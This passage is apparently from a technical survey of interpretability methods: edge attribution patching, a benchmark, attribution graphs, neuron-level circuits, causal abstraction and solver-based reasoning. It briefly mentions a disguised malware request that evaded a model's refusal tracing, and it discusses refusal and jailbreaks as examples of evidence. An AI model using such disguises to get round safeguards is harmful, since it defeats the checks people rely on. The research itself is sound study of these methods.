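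Calculating this score also produces the one-step correction, which is part of the numerator. The score is therefore most useful for deciding which components need extra steps or an exact patch. Patching a head exactly takes only one forward run, so that may be the simplest option for a short list of flagged heads.

### Scoring connections with EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same approximation to connections between components. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so changing the output of component $u$ changes the input of a later component $v$ by the same amount, apart from the rescaling in layer normalisation. EAP scores the connection by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient of $M$ with respect to $v$'s input.

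EAP-IG replaces that one gradient with an average over $m$ points between the two prompts:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \big(z_u^{\text{clean}} - z_u^{\text{corrupted}}\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big),$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$, and $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Averaging the gradient at five points in the earlier example gives an effect of 0.69 instead of 3. This version, EAP-IG-inputs, needs about $m$ passes through the model. A second version, EAP-IG-activations, interpolates the activations one layer at a time and needs about $m$ passes per layer, or 160 instead of 5 for a model with 32 layers.

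The points between the prompts do not correspond to real words, a weakness shared by Integrated Gradients on input tokens. The inputs version also loses completeness, because it multiplies the whole change in $u$ by an average gradient, although $u$ may change mostly on a small part of the path. Like exact patching, EAP-IG tests each connection separately, so it can miss two connections that can substitute for each other.

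### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Until recently, researchers tended to test each new circuit-finding method in their own way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a shared test. The track relevant here tests whether a method can find a small set of connections that reproduces the model's behaviour. The other track concerns where a model represents a particular variable.

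To score a circuit, the benchmark leaves its connections alone and gives all the others their values from a counterfactual prompt. If $m(C)$ is the resulting logit difference, $m(N)$ that of the full model and $m(\emptyset)$ that of the model with every connection replaced, then

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $f$ is the recovered share from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit. The benchmark calculates $f$ for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. The area between the resulting curve and the line $f = 1$ is the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that lower the score of the right answer.

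These are some of the CMD scores. The last two tasks are multiple-choice questions, one about the colour of an object described in the prompt and the other from the harder part of a set of school science questions.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Colours, Llama-3.1 8B | Science, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
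| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs is the best method on average, but its advantage over plain EAP comes mostly from the smaller models. On Llama, the largest model in the benchmark, EAP did as well or better on four of the five tasks and scored 0.01 worse on the fifth, arithmetic. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen. The team ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow, and even an exact effect for one connection may not predict what happens when many change at once.

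A low CMD shows that a circuit behaves like the model, but it does not show that the model uses that circuit. To test this, the benchmark includes a small model trained to solve the names task with a known circuit. EAP-IG-inputs scores a connection from that circuit higher than one from outside it 71% of the time, and EAP-IG-activations does so 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

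Combining methods can help. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that learns which connections to remove. Average CPR rose from 1.59 for EAP-IG-inputs alone to 1.83, while CMD stayed at 0.03. They used only GPT-2 Small and the smallest Qwen model.

### How stable the circuits are

Mondorf and colleagues also report that they could not exactly reproduce the benchmark's published baseline scores. Zhang and Wang cite a 2026 variance analysis in which Méloux, Peyrard and Portet found that EAP-IG's results were unstable when the prompts or the method's settings changed. A circuit diagram from a single run may therefore contain connections that another sample of prompts would not produce.

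A more basic worry is that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025). The paper's title, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and an explicit alternative to test it against. To do this for a circuit, a researcher could repeat the search on several samples of prompts, report how often each connection reappears, and run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights.

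### RelP on Llama 3.1

RelP (relevance patching) changes the gradient calculation instead of using a path. It treats the attention weights, the divisor in layer normalisation and the gates inside the MLPs as constants during the backward pass. Llama's MLPs use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. At $x = -1.28$ the function outputs −0.28, but its curve is flat there, so input times gradient gives a score of 0. With the gate frozen at 0.22, the score is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which matches the output.

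*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares RelP with Integrated Gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. The model chose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The team ranked MLP neurons by each method, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. They also did the reverse to check that the behaviour disappeared without the circuit. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons, and ten backward passes instead of one.

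RelP was also better at finding the connections between neurons. Keeping about 10% of the candidate connections preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. Arora and colleagues report that RelP was also the best attribution method on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. However, it did not improve results for every kind of component. Because it freezes the attention weights, it also misses any effect a neuron has by changing where a head attends.

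### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces a single answer back through individual features instead of whole heads and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one.

The first step is to train a stand-in for the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Anthropic uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

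$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ holds the features at layer $\ell'$, nearly all of which are zero, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ converts them into a prediction of the MLP output $y^\ell$. A feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of near-identical features passing along the same information, which shortens the graphs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

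In a small 18-layer test model, replacing the MLPs with the transcoder preserved the top prediction on only half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

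Freezing these parts makes the effect of one feature on the next linear, so the researchers can draw it as a weighted arrow. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has weight $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, the activation of $s$ multiplied by the strength of the connection. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

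Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune them, the researchers ignore the signs, rescale the arrows into each feature so that they sum to 1, and add up the strength of every route to the answer. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of rescaled arrows, the total influence is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Suppose "Texas" features supply 50% of the input to features that promote "Austin", and "Dallas" features supply 60% of the input to the "Texas" features. The route from "Dallas" through "Texas" has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A direct arrow from "Dallas" to "Austin" with a strength of 0.1 brings the total influence of "Dallas" to 0.4. Removing the features with little influence on the answer typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%.

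Finally, the researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. To test the graph, they strengthen or suppress a group in the original model and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

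In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues took the "California" features from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, activated them in the Dallas run and suppressed the "Texas" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain that answer, so the intermediate step must have affected it.

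Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before running the interventions, which makes the result more persuasive. Some of the reported changes in other features are less informative, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. The team considers changes in the model's answer the most important evidence.

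Ameisen and colleagues found a less familiar route for the sum 36 + 59, in which one group of features worked out the last digit and another estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. But suppressing the features for the second number's final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if both numbers had ended in 6, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

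### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of the mechanism.

Some of the rest is in the error terms. The Haiku transcoder's normalised reconstruction error averaged 21.7% across layers, even with 235 features per token. The error can be much worse on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malware with erratic capitals and misspellings, almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

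Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't show why a head attended where it did, as in the "Aunt Sally" case. By default, they also leave out inactive features, which may be needed to explain why a model invented a fact. Haiku, for example, has features for declining to answer, and recognising a familiar name switches them off.

The local replacement model can also respond differently from the original model to an intervention. In tests on the 18-layer model, the two responded similarly one layer after an intervention (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew in later layers. A feature's influence in the graph still predicted fairly well how much suppressing it would affect other features (a rank correlation of 0.72). The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but researchers have to test any route that matters.

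An outsider can build such graphs for open models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). The model still needs a transcoder, which can take a lot of compute to train.

### Features or neurons

That expense is one reason to ask whether learned features are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons performed much worse than transcoder features, but they used only neurons above an activation threshold. Arora and colleagues object that the simplest comparison would have kept the gradient-based tracing and replaced the features with ordinary neurons. They also found that earlier studies had often used an MLP's final output as the baseline, although its neurons are the entries of its expanded inner vector. Circuits made from the inner vector were about 100 times smaller than those made from the output, and with RelP they were as small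 as circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues then rebuilt the Texas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used RelP to select 257 neurons, picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into the same kinds of groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Because the model and units were different, the agreement makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of the transcoder. However, the team knew which groups to look for when picking neurons by hand, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

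The case for neurons grew stronger in late 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons have an understandable role. A neuron's positive and negative activations may do different things, so Cammarata counts each half separately. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what qualifies as a single job.

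In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

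The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A neuron could add one concept at a time and still serve several functions across different texts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

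Understanding each neuron may still not be enough to understand an answer. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a Qwen mixture-of-experts model needs. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and left the shared expert untouched, prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining an answer from a larger model would therefore mean accounting for more neurons, even if each one were easier to label.

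Neurons now seem a better starting point than learned features for tracing a route through an open model. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so a trace doesn't end at an uninterpretable error term. Learned features may still give a shorter graph when many neurons have the same function.

### Describing the graph automatically

Labelling remains slow and error-prone with either unit. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features even in arithmetic, where they could check every two-digit sum. They mistook a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5 when they looked only at example texts. Such errors are harder to catch in ordinary language, where nobody can list every possible input.

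Arora and colleagues say that neuron circuits need a principled way to group the neurons and better automatic descriptions of both neurons and groups. Their follow-up, *ADAG: Automatically describing attribution graphs* (2026), presents an automated pipeline intended to supply both. Automatic labels still need testing by intervention. For example, when Arora and colleagues suppressed their hand-picked "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state.

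Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully through their components and interactions. Over the past year, the team has turned towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular unwanted actions and monitoring reasoning that a model does not write down.

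## Testing a proposed algorithm against the model

Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm, whereas circuit tracing starts with a model's components and looks for a description of what they do. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the language model might be using, as a small causal model with named variables, and proposes which activation holds each variable. The researcher then intervenes on both the algorithm and the language model to see whether they respond in the same way.

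### Swapping a variable in both

Suppose a model can add three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it first computes a + b and then adds c. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, the sum a + b, and the researcher thinks a particular activation stores it.

On the base input 1, 2, 3, the inner sum is 1 + 2 = 3 and the output is 6. On the source input 4, 5, 6, the inner sum is 4 + 5 = 9. Running the algorithm on the base input with the inner sum set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same swap in the model, running it on 1, 2, 3 but overwriting the chosen activation with its value from the 4, 5, 6 run. If the model also outputs 12, the algorithm has predicted the effect correctly. This swap, called an interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching in which the algorithm must predict the exact new output.

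Repeating the test on many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathcal{A}_{V \leftarrow V(s_i)}(x_i) = \mathcal{N}_{h \leftarrow h(s_i)}(x_i)\,\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the algorithm, $\mathcal{N}$ is the model, $x_i$ is a base input and $s_i$ is a source input. $V$ is the variable, and $h$ is the activation that supposedly holds it.

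The choice of inputs determines which algorithms the test can distinguish. A model that computed a + (b + c) would compute b + c = 11 on the source input above, and swapping in that value would also give 1 + 11 = 12, so this pair of inputs cannot separate the two algorithms. With the source input 4, 5, 9, swapping in a + b still gives 12, but swapping in b + c gives 15, and swapping in an activation that carries all three numbers would give 18. Mueller and colleagues warn that careless sampling can leave out source inputs that reveal such differences.

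### Distributed alignment search

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so that swapping any one of them does little. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions instead. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of directions $k$, and starts with $k$ random directions at right angles to one another, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. If $h_x$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source inputs, the swap produces

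$$h = h_x + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_x).$$

For example, let $R$ be the single direction (0.6, 0.8), $h_x$ = (2, 1) and $h_s$ = (3, 4). The component along this direction is 2 for the base activation and 5 for the source activation, so the swap adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation and gives (3.8, 3.4). The perpendicular component does not change. Training adjusts only $R$, not the model's weights, to make the model more likely to give the answer the algorithm predicts after each swap. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs.

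Searching over rotated directions can reveal a variable that a search over groups of neurons misses. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe earlier work on a small network that judged whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, both matching or both differing. One algorithm for this task checks each pair separately and then compares the results. These intermediate checks matched directions in the network but no groups of neurons.

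In 2023 Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, on the task of deciding whether a price lies between two numbers. Their variant, boundless DAS, learns how many directions a variable needs, so the researcher does not have to fix $k$ (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Bucketing the Good Apples*). This was an early demonstration that the search could run on a model of that size.

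### How Llama works out months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models represent months and weekdays in a circle, which suggested that the model might move six places round a circle of twelve, from August to February. Alternatively, it might add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

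Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find where the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer appear at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either input produced the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and the rate for swapping the answer reached 100%. The pattern was much the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, although the team trained each search separately.

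Copying the answer's activation from a month question into an unrelated addition prompt can distinguish between the two hypotheses. If the model had already computed February, the number 14 should not appear. But in more than 60% of cases, the model gave the sum that ordinary addition predicts. This figure includes some answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model never answered with a month, and questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both lead to March. In the reverse test, copying the activation from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". Such patches worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly.

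The experiment also helps to explain some of the model's mistakes. When Llama answered a month question wrongly, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the patch still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer-18 MLP. These neurons write to features that represent the sum as positions on circles with different periods. The position on the circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit, and the position on the one with a period of 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even. Setting these features to a different sum changed the answers to month, weekday and hour questions, but only when the team made the features ten times as strong as normal. The team suspects that the features may not fully control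 the later steps. The results also come from a single model.

### Which search finds variables best

Besides the circuit track described in the previous section, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a track for locating variables. Each entry names the part of an activation that supposedly holds a variable, and is usually scored by IIA. Some tests ask for the country, continent or language of a city. Swapping the country should change answers about the country but not answers about the language, so copying the whole activation scores badly.

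DAS did best overall, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that uses the proposed algorithm to learn its directions. The others start with fixed units and learn which ones to swap. Sparse-autoencoder features were no better as units than neurons. In this benchmark, "neurons" are the individual entries of an activation vector, mostly in the residual stream. They differ from the MLP neurons discussed in the previous section, so this result does not settle that debate.

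*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on DAS with two non-linear versions. One applies tanh to the features during training, and the other adds a small MLP. The table shows IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Method | City's continent | City's country | City's language | Carry in addition | Position of the right option |
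|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 77 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 66 |
| Selected sparse features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 58 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 46 |
| DAS with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 | – |
| DAS with an MLP | 83 | 70 | 72 | – | 81 |

The gains on cities are large, and the simpler tanh version did as well as the MLP. The tanh version did not help with the carry (the 1 a person carries when adding 17 and 25 on paper), and the MLP version has no score for it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable. The later finding that Llama adds with circular features makes this more plausible, since that account doesn't require a separate carry.

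Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. There is a theorem about how serious this problem can become.

### When any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping between activations and variables, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five assumptions:

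- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the assumption about different activations, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

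The addition example roughly shows why the theorem holds. If an activation identifies the input, a sufficiently complex mapping can do the arithmetic itself, computing a + b from that activation whether or not the network ever did. After the swap, the reverse mapping only has to find an activation that makes the network output 12, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. With a flexible mapping, IIA reached 100% on the task with John and Mary in language models with random weights. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer mapping fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. The linear mapping that ordinary DAS uses followed the model's ability much more closely, but it sometimes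 scored higher than the model, so even a linear mapping can contribute to the measured fit.

A linear search may miss variables that the model stores in a more complex form, but an unrestricted search can find variables that are not there. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues, who call this a dilemma, recommend linear mappings where there is reason to believe the model represents the variable linearly. Otherwise, they recommend comparing accuracy with complexity case by case.

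Geiger and colleagues, who helped develop causal abstraction, accept the theorem. They compare it to an old argument in philosophy that, under loose enough definitions, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. In their view, a complex mapping still shows how someone could, in principle, control the network, so the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But few such claims explain anything. A good explanation should let us predict what the model will do with inputs that weren't used to find the mapping, and an artificial mapping is unlikely to do that.

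One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The flexible mapping's IIA was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a model's answers on altered tasks, such as the price question with amounts in Turkish lira.

The reply is persuasive up to a point, but accepting it means that a high IIA on prompts like those used in training is no longer enough. Nobody has said how different the new prompts must be. The month study does well by this standard because patches between addition and months had the predicted effects, even though its searches never trained on them.

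### What each kind of evidence supports

Many disputes about explanations arise because the evidence answers a weaker question than the claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims with Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence for one kind of claim does not establish the next. They use a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example:

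| Claim | Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce it |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the prompts tested | Whether this is the mechanism behind refusal, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
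| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the safeguards, a certain change would have caused a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a specific change to an open model, since a researcher can rerun the prompt with that change. It is much harder to show that the change corresponds to a human idea, such as recognising a harmful request.

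Even the right kind of evidence may fit more than one hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues call hypotheses that can't be distinguished by the available experiments an equivalence class, and they call a quantity identifiable if the evidence rules out other values for it. With the base input 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 6, the algorithms (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) belong to the same class. Changing the source input to 4, 5, 9 separates them. Researchers who report a high IIA should therefore name the rival algorithms that their chosen inputs could have ruled out.

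Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also treat a good fit as necessary but not sufficient. They test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They create variants of each model by altering components that do not affect the task, then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score near 1 means the comparison cannot tell the models apart. On the task with John and Mary, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. If this holds more widely, researchers could explain a small model and check whether the explanation also applies to a larger model in the same family.

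### Making use of a partial fit

Many searches end with an IIA that is clearly above chance but well below 1. Li and colleagues look for the inputs on which the algorithm fits. They link two inputs if swaps in both directions give the result the algorithm predicts, then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

One test used GPT-2 Small, trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between tokens. One activation seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. This result was hard to interpret because always answering "true" would score about 0.63 if A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time. When the inputs were grouped, the fit was good mainly where "A and B" was false. The answer in those cases is the value of C, so the activation could have been tracking C alone.

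Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and searched again. The search located the new variable almost perfectly, and another round recovered the rest of the formula. This method can turn a failed hypothesis into a better one, but choosing inputs after seeing the results also makes a weak hypothesis look good. A claim limited to one group of inputs is acceptable if someone can tell in advance which inputs it covers, so the team trained classifiers to predict a new input's group from either the truth values of A, B and C or the model's internal features. Both types of classifier worked on unseen inputs.

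### How many swaps are enough

An IIA is also an estimate from a limited sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives margins of error for such scores and for activation patching. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true value lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. With 100 swaps and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is 0.14, so a measured IIA of 0.78 could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.64 to 0.92. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes 738 swaps.

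This formula does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee's simplest correction for repeated checking widens the margin at 1,000 swaps from 0.043 to 0.095. To certify an IIA of at least 0.90 after 1,000 swaps, a researcher who had planned that number in advance would need 943 matches, while one who had checked after every swap would need 995. In Asiaee's experiments, a more elaborate method that adapts to how much the scores vary reduced the number of swaps needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

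Researchers can also run extra tests on cases that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results. For example, if a difficult kind of swap makes up 10% of the intended tests but 50% of those performed, each one should count for 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and each of the others for 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. They also have to state which swaps the score covers. An algorithm might pass when one variable in ten is swapped but fail when half are swapped at once, so the two scores would support different claims.

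These margins cover only sampling error. With enough swaps, a flexible mapping that scores 100% on a network with random weights would pass any threshold. Before certifying a score, a researcher should therefore run the random-weights check used for circuits and test the original result on names or formats that the search never used.

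## Translating a problem into logic for a solver

Developers can hand the reasoning to a program whose algorithm they already know, instead of testing which algorithm a language model follows. Systems that do this are called neuro-symbolic hybrids, and they combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. In the most common design, the language model translates the problem into logic for a solver. If the solver cannot run the translation, the model receives the error message and tries again. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that frontier models already use solvers and proof checkers as tools.

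### One reversed rule

Suppose a bank's assistant receives two statements: every audited loan is documented, and loan 7 is not documented. The question is whether loan 7 was audited. A correct formalisation is

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{Audited}(x) \rightarrow \text{Documented}(x)\big), \qquad \neg\,\text{Documented}(\text{loan}_7),$$

where $\forall x$ means "for every $x$", the arrow means "if … then" and $\neg$ means "not". The solver first assumes that loan 7 was audited. The rule then implies that it is documented, which contradicts the second statement, so loan 7 was not audited.

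Now suppose the language model reverses the arrow, so that the rule becomes "every documented loan is audited". The solver then finds no contradiction whether it assumes that loan 7 was audited or that it wasn't.

| Rule in the formalisation | Assuming loan 7 was audited | Assuming it was not | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited → documented | Contradiction | Consistent | Not audited |
| Documented → audited | Consistent | Consistent | Unknown |

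Both traces are logically valid. The reversed rule runs without an error message, so nothing prompts the model to repair it. If loan 8 is documented, the reversed rule proves that it was audited, even though the original statements don't settle whether it was.

The trace shows exactly which rule the solver used and how the answer follows from it. Someone who can read the formula and compare it with the original sentence could spot the reversal in seconds, but the trace does not mark the rule as wrong. It also does not show why the model wrote the rule that way. Marra and colleagues describe this as a general limit of such systems, whose explanations are faithful only to the symbolic computation. They suggest using other methods, such as circuit analysis, for the rest. With an open model, a researcher could try patching activations at the point where the model writes the arrow.

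### Logic-LM and LINC

Two systems from 2023 established the design for large language models. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used four kinds of solver for different problems, including a theorem prover for general logic and a constraint solver for ordering puzzles. When a solver returned an error, for example because a formula contained a variable without a "for every" or "there exists", *Logic-LM* gave the language model the error message and examples of how to fix similar mistakes. Across five datasets, Pan and colleagues reported average improvements of 39.2% over asking the model directly and 18.4% over chain-of-thought prompting.

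*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten translations of each problem and ran them through the theorem prover Prover9. It discarded translations with syntax errors instead of repairing them, then took a majority vote on the remaining answers. With GPT-4, it answered 98.3% of questions correctly on ProofWriter, a dataset of computer-generated facts and rules, 26 percentage points more than chain of thought. On FOLIO, where experts wrote the problems in more natural English, it scored 72.5% against 75.3% for chain of thought, a difference that could be due to chance.

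Olausson and colleagues also tested whether writing formulas was enough to improve the answers, by having the models write the logic and then answer without the prover. This did not seem to help, so the improvement on ProofWriter probably came from the prover.

Their error analysis found that some translations left out facts too obvious to state. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The prover could not derive that Harry gained knowledge because no formula stated that Harry was a person. In another, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single symbol, so the prover could not derive that the man was German. The prover ran both translations without reporting an error. Provers do catch syntax errors, which occurred in 13% of GPT-4's translations and 38% of those by StarCoder+, a smaller open model.

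These scores are now out of date. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran both systems with DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. ProverQA's problems take six to nine steps, and PrOntoQA consists of simple synthetic chains of rules.

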